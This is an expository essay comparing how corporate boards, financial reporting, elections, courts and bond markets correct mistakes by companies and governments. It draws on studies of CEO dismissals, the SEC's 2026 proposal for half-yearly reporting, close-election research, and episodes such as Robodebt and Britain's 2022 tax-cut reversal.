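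Outside pressure can make boards less patient. Jenter and Lewellen found that the rate of performance-induced departures rose from 6.3 to 11.9 percent a year in the year an activist disclosed a stake above 5 percent and the year after. When large investors sold at least 10 percent of a company's shares within a year, the rate rose to 10.1 percent. Boards seem to respond to both voice and exit, in Hirschman's terms. But bad news about a company could attract activists, drive investors away and lead the board to dismiss the chief executive, so these figures don't show how many departures the investors caused.

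Scandals had a larger effect. Performance-induced departures rose by about ten percentage points, to 16.5 percent a year, in the year that misconduct such as false accounting ended and the year after. Yet misconduct did not noticeably increase departures at companies with very high returns. Boards seemed willing to forgive it when the shares did well, which suggests that a harmful decision can go uncorrected if it makes money.

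### Why so few are fired

Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, asked whether boards dismiss as many chief executives as shareholders would want. He built a model in which a board learns about its chief executive's ability and incurs a cost if it replaces them. Boards dismissed so few chief executives that, according to the model, the average board must have been acting as if each dismissal cost shareholders at least $200 million.

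Severance pay and the search for a successor account for some of this. Taylor concluded that most of it came from entrenchment, meaning that dismissals have drawbacks for directors that shareholders don't share. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where he worked, gives the example of a director who has a personal relationship with the chief executive. In the model, removing entrenchment would raise company value by 3 percent if nothing else changed. But Taylor noted that some job security may help a company attract a talented chief executive, so shareholders might not want to remove all entrenchment.

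Taylor's $200 million estimate depends on the number of forced departures. If Jenter and Lewellen are right that the usual labels miss about half of the departures that poor results cause, boards are less reluctant to dismiss chief executives than the estimate implies. However, Jenter and Lewellen's count of performance-induced departures includes some that the board did not force, such as when a chief executive gives up and retires after three bad years even though the board would have kept her for another five.

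### Dismissed for bad luck

A board that acts quickly can still remove the wrong person. The head of an oil company can't control the price of oil, so a board judging her should compare her results with those of other oil companies. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, studied 3,365 departures between 1993 and 2009 and classed 875 as forced. When an industry's share returns fell from the 90th percentile to the 10th, the chance of a forced departure doubled.

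If a slump raises the rate of dismissal from 2 percent to 4 percent a year, half of the chief executives dismissed during it would have kept their jobs in a boom. Jenter and Kanaan found that slumps raised dismissals mainly among chief executives who were already doing worse than their rivals. So although these dismissals look like false corrections, which voters also make when they punish leaders for bad luck, boards may have been too lenient in the boom rather than too harsh in the slump. A downturn may also reveal weaknesses that good times hide, or call for different skills. *CEO Turnover in a Competitive Assignment Framework* (2010) shows that dismissals in response to industry-wide results can be efficient.

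The link between chief executives' departures and industry returns is disputed. Fee, Hadlock and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Models of CEO Turnover*, reran the analysis with different ways of classifying departures and measuring returns, and the link mostly disappeared. They suspect that journalists are more likely to call a departure a firing when a company has done badly, which would bias any study that relies on press reports. The link between departures and a company's own performance held up in every version. They concluded that boards generally allow for industry conditions.

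*Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (Flepp, 2021) provides a cleaner test of whether luck affects dismissals. It compared companies whose yearly share returns were just above zero with companies whose returns were just below. Which side of zero such a company lands on is a matter of chance, so it is not evidence of how well the chief executive performed. Yet chief executives of companies with barely positive returns were 1.9 percentage points less likely to lose their jobs the next year, a reduction of about half. Chief executives whose companies barely beat the return of the S&P 500 share index were also less likely to lose their jobs than those whose companies barely missed it. Between 1993 and 2018, boards came to care less about whether returns were positive and more about whether they beat the index.

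## Quarterly reporting

Bidders and activist investors have to know about a mistake before they can respond to it, and much of what they know about a listed company comes from its published accounts, which appear every quarter in the United States. A quarterly report can make an error visible, but that is only the second of the four steps from error to change, and somebody with power over the company must still act on the report. Frequent reports therefore don't by themselves make companies easier to correct than a government that faces voters every few years.

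### What a company must file

A company listed in the United States files three quarterly reports a year, each on Form 10-Q. Its annual report, the 10-K, includes the fourth quarter. The 10-Q is due within 40 days of the end of the quarter, or 45 days for the smallest companies. A large company's 10-K is due within 60 days of the end of its fiscal year.

*Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a proposal by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to change these rules, lists what a 10-Q contains. The company must provide financial statements with notes, and its managers must explain the results. The company also discloses lawsuits, defaults on important debts and any material change in its risks. The chief executive and the chief financial officer each sign a certification.

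An outside accountant reviews the quarterly figures but does not audit them. In a review, the accountant mainly questions managers and looks for inconsistent figures, then says whether he knows of any important change the accounts need. In an audit, he also tests the records behind the figures and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. Only the annual accounts need an audit, so a mistake or a false entry in the spring figures may go undetected until the following winter.

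Many companies publish their main results in a press release before they file the 10-Q. The SEC found that larger companies issued such a release for 92 percent of their quarterly and annual reports, and smaller companies for 56 percent. Share prices react mostly to whichever document comes first.

The Shadow SEC (2026), a group that comments on the SEC's proposals, points out that American companies have no general duty to announce important news promptly between reports. They must disclose certain events, such as the departure of a chief executive, within four business days, but a pricing policy that slowly loses money is not one of those events.

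### From a report to a correction

The retailer with the bad pricing policy would report a profit of about $5 million a quarter instead of $7.5 million. If investors expect profit to stay that low, its shares fall from $15 to $10. Some shareholders sell, others demand an explanation, and an activist investor may buy a stake. The directors then question the chief executive, and the correction comes when they make her drop the policy or replace her with someone who will.

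Any of these people may fail to act. The managers who made the mistake also explain the results, and they can blame the weather or the economy. Investors may believe them. Even if the share price falls, boards tend to respond to several years of results rather than one bad report.

Investors also have good reason to doubt a single quarter's results. Suppose the retailer's quarterly profits follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $2 million, and luck in one quarter doesn't carry over to the next. A quarter at least $2.5 million below normal would then happen by chance about one time in ten, but a year at least $10 million below normal less than one time in a hundred. Investors who want the stronger evidence must wait for the annual report, whether the company reports every quarter or every six months.

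Some investors look for evidence outside quarterly reports. A 2025 study by Zsolt Katona and co-authors, which the SEC cites, examined funds that had access to satellite images of retailers' parking lots. The images gave these funds an advantage over other investors, but the study found little sign that share prices reflected the information any sooner.

### A bad decision on January 2

Suppose a large company whose financial year ends on December 31 signs a contract on January 2 to buy its supplies at far too high a price. Deliveries start on July 2 of the following year, so for the first 546 days the company has no costs from the contract to report. The costs first appear in the quarterly report for July to September, which is due by November 9, 676 days after the company signed the contract.

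If the company reported every six months, the January to June reporting period would end just before the first deliveries. The costs would first appear in the annual report, due by March 1 of the third year, 788 days after the decision.

Now suppose that deliveries start at once. The first quarterly report is due by May 10 and the first half-yearly report by August 9.

| When the costs begin | Days until a quarterly report shows them | Days until a half-yearly or annual report shows them | Increase |
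|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 128 | 219 | 71 percent |
| After eighteen months | 676 | 788 | 17 percent |

The increase is even smaller as a share of the total correction delay. If the board takes a year to act after the first report that shows the costs, half-yearly reporting lengthens the delay by 18 percent for the contract that starts at once and by 11 percent for the one that starts later.

A July 2 start is also close to the worst case for half-yearly reporting. Under both systems, the costs would have appeared in a report by August 9 if deliveries had started in May, and by March 1 if they had started in October. Averaged over all possible start dates in the year, half-yearly reporting delays the first report of the costs by about seven weeks.

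Seven weeks can still matter, because a company losing cash quickly may have few of the good options left in August that it had in May. But most of the delay in correcting a slow mistake comes from the nature of the mistake and from the people who have to act on it, and more frequent accounts don't reduce the delay from either.

### Earlier detection or short-term pressure

Frequent reports may also change the decisions managers make. The SEC describes two opposite effects, one of which is that investors who hear from a company less often step in later, so a poor investment or strategy can grow into a bigger problem. The SEC cites a 2018 study by Benedikt Downar and co-authors, whose results suggest that more frequent disclosure helps shareholders stop managers from misusing a company's resources.

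Managers who know investors will judge them every three months may try to make each quarter look good. In a 2005 survey of 400 executives by John Graham and co-authors, 78 percent said they would give up at least a little long-term value to make earnings smoother.

Both effects can occur because a mistake and a sound investment may look alike at first. Suppose the retailer spends $2.5 million a quarter on staff training that will more than pay for itself in three years. Its quarterly profit falls from $7.5 million to $5 million, as it did under the bad pricing policy. If investors push the board to reverse whatever lowered the profit, they will correct the pricing mistake sooner but may also end the training, which would be a false correction. A manager who expects this may never start the training.

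The best-known evidence for short-term pressure comes from the period when the SEC was making companies report more often, half-yearly from 1955 and quarterly from 1970. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (2018), by Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam, uses data from 1950 to 1970 to compare American companies that started reporting more often with similar companies that did not change. It finds that the first group cut investment substantially. The cut could have been an improvement if managers had been wasting money, but the paper concludes that short-term thinking explains the pattern better.

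More recently, Britain made quarterly reports compulsory in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal examined both changes in *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (2017) and found that the requirement had no noticeable effect on how much companies invested, though more analysts followed the companies and more managers published forecasts of their results. Fewer than a tenth of companies stopped reporting quarterly soon after the requirement ended. Those that stopped lost some analysts but did not invest noticeably more.

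These findings don't necessarily conflict. British companies could meet the requirement with a short written statement instead of full accounts, so it may have put less pressure on managers than the American rules did. Investors in the 1950s also had fewer other sources of information, so each new report probably mattered more. For deciding whether to relax the rules today, the British evidence seems more relevant, because it is recent and shows what companies did when they were free to stop reporting quarterly. It gives little reason to expect that long-term investment would surge or that investors would know much less.

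Even in theory, moving to half-yearly reports should do little for very long projects. A manager whose factory will lose money for five years has to report those losses on either schedule. The SEC accepts that reporting frequency is unlikely to affect investments that take five or ten years to pay off, and that executives' pay and their own public forecasts may contribute more to short-term thinking. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (CCMR 2026) also doubts that fewer reports would solve the problem.

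### The proposal to report every six months

On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report, on a new Form 10-S, instead of three quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. Goodwin's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that each company would choose once a year by ticking a box on its annual report. The new form would require the same kinds of information as the 10-Q, with the same deadlines and review by an accountant. The European Union and Britain dropped compulsory quarterly reports in the 2010s, and Japan passed a similar change in 2024.

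Supporters argue that the right frequency depends on the company. A biotechnology firm with no sales may have little to report each quarter except how much cash it has left, and its investors care more about clinical trials. Rice Business' *10-Q Rarely Breaks Earnings News So Why Keep It* describes a letter in which Rice University accounting professor K. Ramesh and his co-authors made this argument and supported giving companies the choice. The SEC also hopes that lower costs will persuade more companies to list their shares. According to Goodwin, the SEC estimates that an average company spends $330,000 a year on three quarterly reports and would spend $132,000 on one half-yearly report.

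The SEC assumes that about a fifth of companies, or 1,195, would switch to half-yearly reports. It puts the proposal's measured benefits at about $394 million a year and its measured costs at about $159 million, according to a summary from MFA (2026), a trade association for hedge funds and similar investors. The first total is almost exactly what 1,195 companies now spend on quarterly reports, and the second is close to what they would spend on half-yearly ones. The SEC therefore seems to have compared the costs of preparing the two kinds of report, without estimating the cost of investors discovering mistakes later.

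That drawback may be small if companies keep publishing quarterly results by choice. In *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*, Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer (2026) expect many companies that switch to semiannual reporting to keep publishing quarterly results, at least at first. Many loans also require borrowers to provide quarterly figures, so a bank could still notice problems early even if the public could not.

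A greater concern is which companies would stop reporting quarterly. Cohen and his colleagues, who are corporate lawyers, expect smaller companies to be the most likely to give up quarterly disclosure altogether, and fewer analysts follow such companies. The SEC acknowledges that managers sometimes have reasons to hide bad news. If badly run companies are the most eager to report less, the average delay of seven weeks will mainly affect the companies that most need outside correction.

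By August 8, 99.5 percent of more than 170,000 original public comment letters opposed the change, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. The count comes from Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University. His *SEC Semi-Annual Reporting Proposal Tracker* (2026) explains that language models classified the letters, and that a second company's model gave the same classification for 132 of 137 letters in an early check. Keep It Quarterly's campaign page, *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), says that SEC chairman Paul Atkins thought the letters reflected a misunderstanding of the proposal.

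The classification seems sound, but people who write to a regulator, often at a campaign's request, are not a representative sample of the public. In surveys, those who use the reports and those who prepare them tend to disagree. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 62 percent of 2,500 investment professionals in a CFA Institute survey opposed replacing quarterly reports with half-yearly ones. In a 2019 survey of 183 listed companies by the Nasdaq stock exchange, 75 percent thought that they or their investors would benefit from half-yearly reporting.

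Several organisations that represent or protect investors want the SEC to simplify quarterly reports instead of making them less frequent. They include NASAA (2026), which represents state securities regulators, and the Investment Adviser Association. Simpler reports would save companies some money without delaying disclosure.

Wharton School professors Catherine Schrand, Christina Zhu, Paul Fischer and Richard Lambert argue in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (November 2026) that the proposal overstates the benefits of half-yearly reporting and understates its harms. The SEC's own analysis relies on Lambert's earlier finding that better disclosure can lower the return investors demand from a company.

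The SEC had not adopted the rule by early December 2026, so American companies still had to report every quarter. Almazora quotes a forensic accountant, Daniel Brinks, who thinks the one-sided comments make a lawsuit more likely if the agency adopts the rule unchanged.

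## Elections and the other checks on governments

The wait of about four years between national elections matters less if voters use elections well, or if others can force a government to change course in the meantime.

### Punishing a leader or choosing a better one

An election can correct a government in two ways. Voters may punish a leader for bad results by removing her, which gives leaders a reason to work for good ones. Or they may treat the results as evidence of her ability and replace her if a challenger seems likely to do better.

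In *Incumbent Performance and Electoral Control* (1986), the political scientist John Ferejohn analysed how voters use elections to punish leaders. In his model, all politicians are equally able, and voters see a leader's results but not the effort or luck behind them. Voters re-elect the leader if the results meet a standard they have set.

Suppose each unit of a leader's effort produces 10 units of results in a good term and 6 in a bad one. Good and bad terms are equally likely, and keeping her job is worth at most 4 units of effort to her. If voters insist on 40 units of results, she delivers them in good terms and makes no effort in bad ones, which averages 20. If voters ask for only 24, she delivers 24 every time. The lower standard serves voters better, although it lets her work less in good terms.

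Under the lower standard, no leader ever loses her job, but the threat of defeat makes her work. So if a country's leaders rarely lose elections, its voters may control them very well or hardly at all.

James Fearon, another political scientist, argued in a 1999 essay that voters mostly try to choose good leaders rather than punish bad performance. In Ferejohn's model, voters lose nothing by carrying out their threat to remove a leader, because the replacement will be exactly as good. But if politicians differ even slightly, voters do better on election day by picking whoever seems more able, even if that is the leader they had threatened to remove.

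Voters find it hard to choose well when results are noisy. Suppose that half of all politicians are competent, and that a competent leader gets good results in 70 percent of terms and an incompetent one in 40 percent. After a bad first term, the chance that the leader is competent falls from a half to a third, so voters should prefer an untried challenger. At the first election they would remove 60 percent of incompetent leaders and 30 percent of competent ones. A third of the removals would be false corrections, even though voters made the best use of what they knew.

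There is evidence for both accounts. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) found that Brazilian mayors who could run again misused 27 percent less public money than mayors in their final term, as Ferejohn's model predicts. By contrast, Lee, Moretti and Butler concluded in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (2004) that the need to win votes does not pull members of the US House of Representatives towards the political centre, and that voters choose between two candidates' policies but have little influence on what either candidate does in office.

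### What a close election can show

Voters tend to remove governments in bad times, so simply comparing countries that changed their government with countries that kept it would be misleading. A new government may look like a failure because it inherited a recession, or a success because the recession was about to end anyway.

Close elections offer a way around this problem. When a governing party wins or loses by half a percentage point, chance could easily have reversed the result. Across many such elections, the countries that narrowly kept their government should resemble those that narrowly replaced it, so later differences between them probably come from the election result.

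Few elections are that close, so researchers also use wider margins to estimate what happens at a tie. Let *X* be the challenger's winning margin, which is negative if the challenger lost, and let *T* be 1 if the challenger won and 0 otherwise. The researchers then fit

change in performance = α + β₁*X* + β₂*XT* + γ*T*.

This equation describes two straight lines, one for elections that incumbents won and one for elections they lost. The gap between the lines at *X* = 0 is γ, the estimated effect of replacing the incumbent. Economists call the method a regression discontinuity design.

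Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers fails if incumbents can rig a close count, because the two groups would then differ in more than the result. Researchers can test for this by checking whether incumbents win suspiciously many of the closest races.

### What happens after an incumbent loses

Marx, Pons and Rollet (2025), in *Electoral Turnovers*, applied the method to 1,817 parliamentary and 671 presidential elections, 2,488 in total, held at the national level between 1946 and 2018 in 201 countries and territories. They counted an election as a turnover if the incumbent candidate or party did not win the most votes in a presidential election or the most seats in a parliamentary one.

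For each election, they compared a country's average performance over the next four years with its performance in the year before. Their economic index combined inflation, unemployment, growth in income per person, and trade as a share of the economy. The main estimate used 763 elections with margins below about 13.5 percentage points.

A turnover improved the economic index by 0.27 standard deviations. If such changes follow a bell curve, that would move a country from the median to about the 61st percentile. Inflation improved by 0.43 standard deviations and trade by 0.25. Unemployment also seemed to fall, though this could be chance. Economic growth barely changed.

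The gains were small at first and grew until about the third year after the election. A government that makes a mistake a year after taking office may not face voters for another three years, and the country may then wait three more years for the full benefit of replacing it. Part of that second wait is unavoidable because new economic policies take time to work.

Marx and colleagues looked for the cause of the improvement. New governments changed spending, taxes and debt more than re-elected ones did, though in no consistent direction. The benefits were concentrated in countries that already had a problem. Where inflation had been above the median before the election, a turnover lowered it by 0.92 standard deviations, but where inflation had been low, it made almost no difference. Unemployment followed the same pattern. This is the study's best evidence that turnovers correct errors, because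 new leaders improved what had been going wrong.

Perceived corruption also fell after turnovers, and the gap widened during the term. Marx and colleagues suggest that new leaders work harder because they still have a reputation to build, while long-serving leaders may have learned how to profit from office. They found no sign that winning challengers were more able than the incumbents they beat, although they measured ability only roughly, by how well the winner did at the next election. On this evidence, elections improve performance more through leaders' incentives, as in Ferejohn's model, than by selecting better leaders.

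Incumbents who nearly lose are probably worse than average, so the result may not apply to popular governments. To test this, the researchers looked at incumbents who faced re-election after oil prices had moved against their country, since these leaders could be in trouble because of bad luck. The benefit of replacing them was smaller but still positive, between 0.13 and 0.19 standard deviations. A different method, covering all elections with margins of up to ten points, found gains of 0.16 to 0.18 on a broader index that also included human development and democracy.

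The estimated economic gain was also larger where courts and legislatures had little power over the government (0.36 standard deviations) than where they had more (0.16). The difference could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if stronger courts and legislatures correct some errors before election day.

These findings are good evidence that replacing leaders helps, but much weaker evidence that voters can tell which leaders to replace, because the method relies on elections decided by luck. If anything, voters seem too lenient. When an incumbent narrowly won, the country did worse on average than it would have under the challenger, so half of the voters had supported the worse choice. Taylor similarly concluded that company boards dismissed too few chief executives.

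### Do voters know whom to blame?

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that voters often punish leaders for events outside their control. Their best-known example is a series of shark attacks that killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916. They estimated that the attacks reduced President Woodrow Wilson's share of the vote in the state's beach counties by about three percentage points that November. They also estimated that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in the 2000 presidential election because their states had been too dry or too wet.

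The shark result is disputed. In 2018 Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall examined fatal shark attacks throughout American history and found that they had no consistent effect on presidential elections. They also showed that the New Jersey estimate depended on questionable choices, such as which counties to include. Achen and Bartels replied that isolated attacks elsewhere were a poor test, because the attacks of 1916 had ruined the summer season for a stretch of seaside resorts.

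Fowler and Hall's criticism makes the shark story weak evidence for any general claim about voters, but other research supports the same conclusion. Marx and colleagues cite research by Rabah Arezki and co-authors showing that incumbents often lose support after an oil shock, much as boards may dismiss chief executives during a slump in their industry.

Voters seem to use little of a leader's record, which is a more serious problem for correction. Achen and Bartels found that American presidential elections depend heavily on income growth in roughly the last six months before the vote, and hardly at all on growth earlier in the term. Jenter and Lewellen found that corporate boards also have short memories, but boards still take account of three or four years. A president whose policies cause a recession in his first year and a recovery in his fourth may gain votes overall.

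Voters may also reward the wrong policy. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in a 2009 study that American voters rewarded presidents' parties for spending on relief after natural disasters but not for spending on preparing for them. They estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about 15 dollars of future damage. A government that makes the costly mistake of neglecting flood defences may therefore gain votes for the emergency payments that follow.

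If voters judge badly because they lack information, giving them more should help. In the Metaketa I project, separate teams of researchers planned seven randomised trials in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, India, Mexico and Uganda, and completed all but the one in India. Before an election, they told randomly chosen voters how their politicians had performed, using evidence such as audits of municipal spending or legislators' attendance records. The teams agreed in advance how they would combine their results, so nobody could pick out the most striking ones afterwards.

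Thad Dunning and his co-authors reported in 2019 that, across the trials, neither good news nor bad news noticeably affected whether people voted for the incumbent. The trials tested modest campaigns, in which a voter might get a leaflet or watch a short video, so they don't show that information never matters. In an earlier study of Brazil, Ferraz and Finan found that publishing audits before an election hurt corrupt mayors, especially where a local radio station could spread the news. People may respond more to a scandal that all their neighbours are discussing than to a fact they learned privately.

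### How often American incumbents lose

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were unusually hard on incumbents. According to Gioino's *Voters were sick of incumbents* (2026), Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, only the third time in 50 years that both had changed hands at once. In exit polls, voters named the cost of living and government corruption as their main concerns.

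The Associated Press counted 37 House members who lost in the general election and 11 who lost their party's primary (ABC News, *110 House members and 19 senators will not return to their seats*, 2026). The other 62 of the 110 departing members did not seek re-election. About 373 members did, and 87 percent of them won. Senators did worse, and about a third of those who ran (eight) lost.

The 48 defeats in the House were the most since 2010, when 58 members lost, according to Brookings (2026), a research institute in Washington. Only 15 lost in 2024, about 4 percent of those who ran. House terms last two years, so voters removed members at an annual rate of about 2 percent in the 2024 elections and 7 percent in the 2026 elections.

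Incumbents in other American offices are also fairly safe. Ballotpedia's *Election results, 2025* (2025) reports that 89 percent of incumbents won in the state and big-city elections it covered in November 2025, compared with 95 percent in 2024. *Republican incumbents lost primaries* (Ryan, 2026) reports that 3.6 percent of state legislators seeking re-election lost in the 2026 primaries.

These rates understate the pressure on incumbents, because politicians who expect to lose often retire first. But the midterms show how imprecise an election can be. In the exit poll that Gioino cites, 62 percent of voters disapproved of President Donald Trump, who was not on the ballot and whose term runs until January 2029. Voters could take away his party's majorities in Congress, which makes it harder for him to get new laws passed, but he can still veto bills that would repeal old ones.

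*Long-Term Consequences of Election Results* (2015) gives reason to doubt that incumbents win so often because they follow their voters' wishes, an explanation Ferejohn's model would allow. It compared districts where a Republican barely won with districts where one barely lost. In the US House between 1946 and 2010, a narrowly elected Republican was 39 percentage points more likely to vote conservatively than a Democrat from the same kind of district. If politicians adapted to their districts, that gap should have shrunk over time, but they did not adapt, and voters did not systematically replace them. The party that won by luck was still more likely than not to hold the seat ten years later.

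### How long a policy outlasts the vote

Removing a leader does not repeal her laws. Laws and many of the agencies that carry them out can last decades longer than the governments that created them.

In a 2023 paper, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tracked more than 800 state policies that American voters had decided in close referendums since 1900. Passing a referendum made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in operation 20, 40 or 100 years later, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*. Smaller samples of laws passed by Congress and state legislatures, and of referendums in other countries, showed similar persistence.

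Freitas-Groff compared policies that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed, using the same reasoning as the studies of close elections. A policy that won 51 percent of the vote had about as much public support as one that won 49 percent, so if voters or legislators had kept reconsidering them, the two should have been about equally likely to be in place later. Many of the rejected policies passed within a few years or decades, but then the gap stopped closing. After a century, nearly 80 percent of the narrowly approved policies were in place, compared with nearly 40 percent of the narrowly rejected ones.

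A good law ought to last, so persistence alone doesn't show error. But the figures allow a rough estimate of the minimum share of states with the wrong policy. Among 100 pairs of similar states in which one narrowly passed a law and the other narrowly rejected it, about 80 of the states that passed it and about 40 of those that rejected it would have the law a century later. The two states must therefore differ in at least 40 pairs. If the same policy would be right for both states in a pair, one state in each of those 40 pairs has the wrong one, so at least 40 of the 200 states, or a fifth, are in error.

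The true share could be higher, because both states in a pair can be wrong, or lower, because a law that suits one state may not suit its neighbour. A close vote may mean that the choice mattered little, so a wrong choice would do little harm. However, Freitas-Groff found that policies with large effects on a state's budget lasted about as long as minor ones, so trivial laws alone do not explain the result.

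Half of the errors in this example could be good policies that a state never adopted. Boaz's list of long-lived government mistakes, which includes Prohibition and airline regulation, leaves out errors of this kind. Companies make errors of omission too, and a product that a firm never launched doesn't appear in its accounts.

Freitas-Groff argues that policies persist because people stop paying attention to them. A referendum puts a policy in the news for a few months, then politicians and voters turn to other subjects and nobody reopens the question. Policies that affected more people directly, or that got more news coverage before the vote, persisted less. He found little sign that policies last because they win people over. Even repeated elections are therefore unlikely to correct errors that have dropped out of public debate.

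### Checks that don't wait for an election

Courts can act between elections, but they decide whether a policy is lawful, not whether it is wise. In 2016 the Australian government expanded an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to detect benefit overpayments. It spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year, so it miscalculated debts for people with irregular work. The governing coalition won the election of May 2019 while the scheme was still running. That November, facing a court case, the government conceded that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and in 2020 it agreed to repay more than A$700 million. The court case led to a correction that the election had not, but it still took over three years.

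In a parliamentary system, legislators can remove the government with a vote of no confidence. On May 24, 2018, a Spanish court found that the governing People's Party had benefited from a bribery scheme. Parliament voted the prime minister, Mariano Rajoy, out of office eight days later. Parliament acted quickly after the ruling, but the bribery had taken place between 1999 and 2005, so the correction took more than a decade overall.

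A party may also turn on a leader who threatens its chances at the next election. In April 1989 Margaret Thatcher's government introduced the poll tax, a flat local tax on each adult, in Scotland, and extended it to England and Wales a year later. The tax caused riots and helped give the opposition a large lead in opinion polls. Conservative members of parliament forced Thatcher out in November 1990, partly over the tax and partly over Europe. Her successor's government announced in March 1991 that it would replace the tax, which ended in April 1993. Britain held no general election between the tax's introduction and the decision to abolish it, but members of parliament were responding to the prospect of losing the next one.

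Investors can pressure a government within days. Suppose a government must borrow $200 billion this year and a new policy makes investors demand an interest rate one percentage point higher. The government pays an extra $2 billion a year until it repays the debt, and it faces the higher rate again on next year's borrowing. Households notice too if banks raise mortgage rates.

### Britain in September 2022 and the United States in April 2025

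On September 23, 2022, less than three weeks after Liz Truss became Britain's prime minister, her chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion a year of tax cuts without saying how he would pay for them. He did not publish the usual independent forecast of their effect on the public finances. Investors sold British government bonds, and the interest rate on 30-year bonds rose from below 4 percent to about 5 percent within days.

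| Date | Days since the announcement | Event |
|---|---|---|
| September 26 | 3 | The pound falls to its lowest ever value against the dollar |
| September 28 | 5 | The Bank of England starts an emergency programme of bond purchases |
| October 3 | 10 | Kwarteng drops the tax cut for the highest earners |
| October 14 | 21 | Truss dismisses Kwarteng and abandons her plan to stop a rise in company tax |
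| October 17 | 24 | The new chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, cancels most of the remaining tax cuts |
| October 20 | 27 | Truss announces her resignation |

The government reversed most of its policy in 24 days, less than a third of the time Coca-Cola took to bring back its old recipe, and two leaders lost their posts. Investors made the error visible and expensive, but the power to cancel the tax cut lay with Conservative members of parliament. Many of them had threatened to vote against the plan, so a leader with a loyal party might have held out longer.

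The American reversal was faster but less complete. On April 2, 2025, President Trump announced a tariff of at least 10 percent on most imports, with much higher rates for dozens of countries. The S&P 500 share index fell by more than 10 percent over the next two days. Investors usually buy US government bonds when shares fall, which lowers interest rates, but in the following week they sold bonds too, and the interest rate on ten-year bonds rose from about 4 percent to about 4.5 percent.

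The higher tariffs took effect just after midnight on April 9. That afternoon, seven days after announcing them, Trump suspended them for 90 days for every country except China. He told reporters he had been watching the bond market and that people had been getting nervous. But the 10 percent tariff stayed, the rate for China went up, and new country-by-country rates took effect in August.

The courts took much longer than the bond market to act on the same tariffs. The US Court of International Trade ruled most of them unlawful on May 28, 2025, but the government kept collecting them while it appealed. The Supreme Court ruled against them in February 2026, more than ten months after the announcement. Its decision rejected the legal basis for the tariffs, while pressure from the bond market had only delayed some of them.

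### Errors that lenders do not notice

Investors in government bonds care mainly about whether the government will repay them and how much inflation will reduce the value of the repayment. They therefore react quickly to large, sudden policies that are likely to affect borrowing or prices. The British tax cuts and the American tariffs were both of this kind, and each came in a single announcement that investors could judge the same day.

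Most government mistakes give lenders no reason to sell bonds. If an education ministry adopts a poor method of teaching children to read, the harm may take ten years to appear and may never affect the government's ability to repay its debts. Lenders had even less reason to object to Robodebt, because it was supposed to save the government money. Similarly, company boards seemed to forgive misconduct when the shares did well.

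Lenders can also miss errors in the public finances. For most of the 2000s, investors charged the Greek government only slightly more interest than the German government, while Greece borrowed heavily and understated its deficits. Greek interest rates rose sharply only after a new government revealed in October 2009 that the deficit was far larger than its predecessor had reported. By then the debt was too large for Greece to repay without rescue loans and years of spending cuts.

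When investors do react, their reaction may be a poor guide to the size of the mistake. British pension funds had invested with borrowed money in ways that forced them to sell government bonds when bond prices fell, which pushed prices down further. *Fire Sales of Safe Assets*, by Gábor Pintér, Emil Siriwardane and Danny Walker, estimates that this forced selling caused at least half of the fall in bond prices during the 2022 crisis. The same tax plan might have survived longer if the pension funds had borrowed less.

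## Leaders, decisions and organisations compared

Comparing firms with governments makes most sense if elections put the same kind of pressure on politicians as markets put on managers. Economists have disagreed about whether elections do this since at least the 1950s.

In a 1958 article, Gary Becker proposed that an ideal democracy would resemble an ideal market, with parties competing freely for votes as firms compete for customers. According to *Political Entry, Public Policies, and the Economy* (Mulligan and Tsui, 2008), Becker thought a government had a monopoly on making laws only until the next election, when rivals could compete for that power. He suspected that real politics fell at least as far short of the ideal as real markets did.

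### Do parties compete as firms do?

The most obvious difference is that Ford and General Motors can both sell cars in the same town, but a country can have only one rate of social security tax. Stigler's 1972 paper *Economic Competition and Political Competition* denied that this difference was basic. What voters get depends on a law's funding and enforcement as well as its wording. He thought a party with 51 percent of the vote can do very little, while one that wins 65 percent twice in a row can do considerably more, so political success comes in degrees, as a firm's does.

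Stigler also argued that small cities compete for residents as firms compete for customers, because a family that dislikes a city's taxes or schools can move. This partly answers the complaint that taxpayers can't take their business elsewhere. But moving house costs far more than changing restaurants, and Stigler accepted that a city can stay badly run for longer when moving is expensive. Brown and Santoni (1980), in *Economic competition and political competition*, re-estimated the equations Stigler had used to test his wider theory and questioned how far the data supported it.

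Donald Wittman argued in a 1989 article and a 1995 book, *The Myth of Democratic Failure*, that democracies tend to produce efficient results. He argued that theories of government failure usually assume that voters are very foolish, competition is weak or political bargains are hard to strike. In his view, voters who can't follow tax policy can still rely on a party's reputation, as shoppers rely on a brand, and challengers have a strong incentive to publicise a government's mistakes.

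Boudreaux (1996) reviewed the book in *Was Your High-School Civics Teacher Right After All?* and found much of it insightful, but considered its uncritical analogy between politics and markets a fatal flaw. Another economist, Bryan Caplan, objected that many voters hold systematically mistaken beliefs, especially about economics. In *Reply to Caplan*, Wittman (2005) agreed that people are more likely to be irrational or uninformed when the consequences for them are small.

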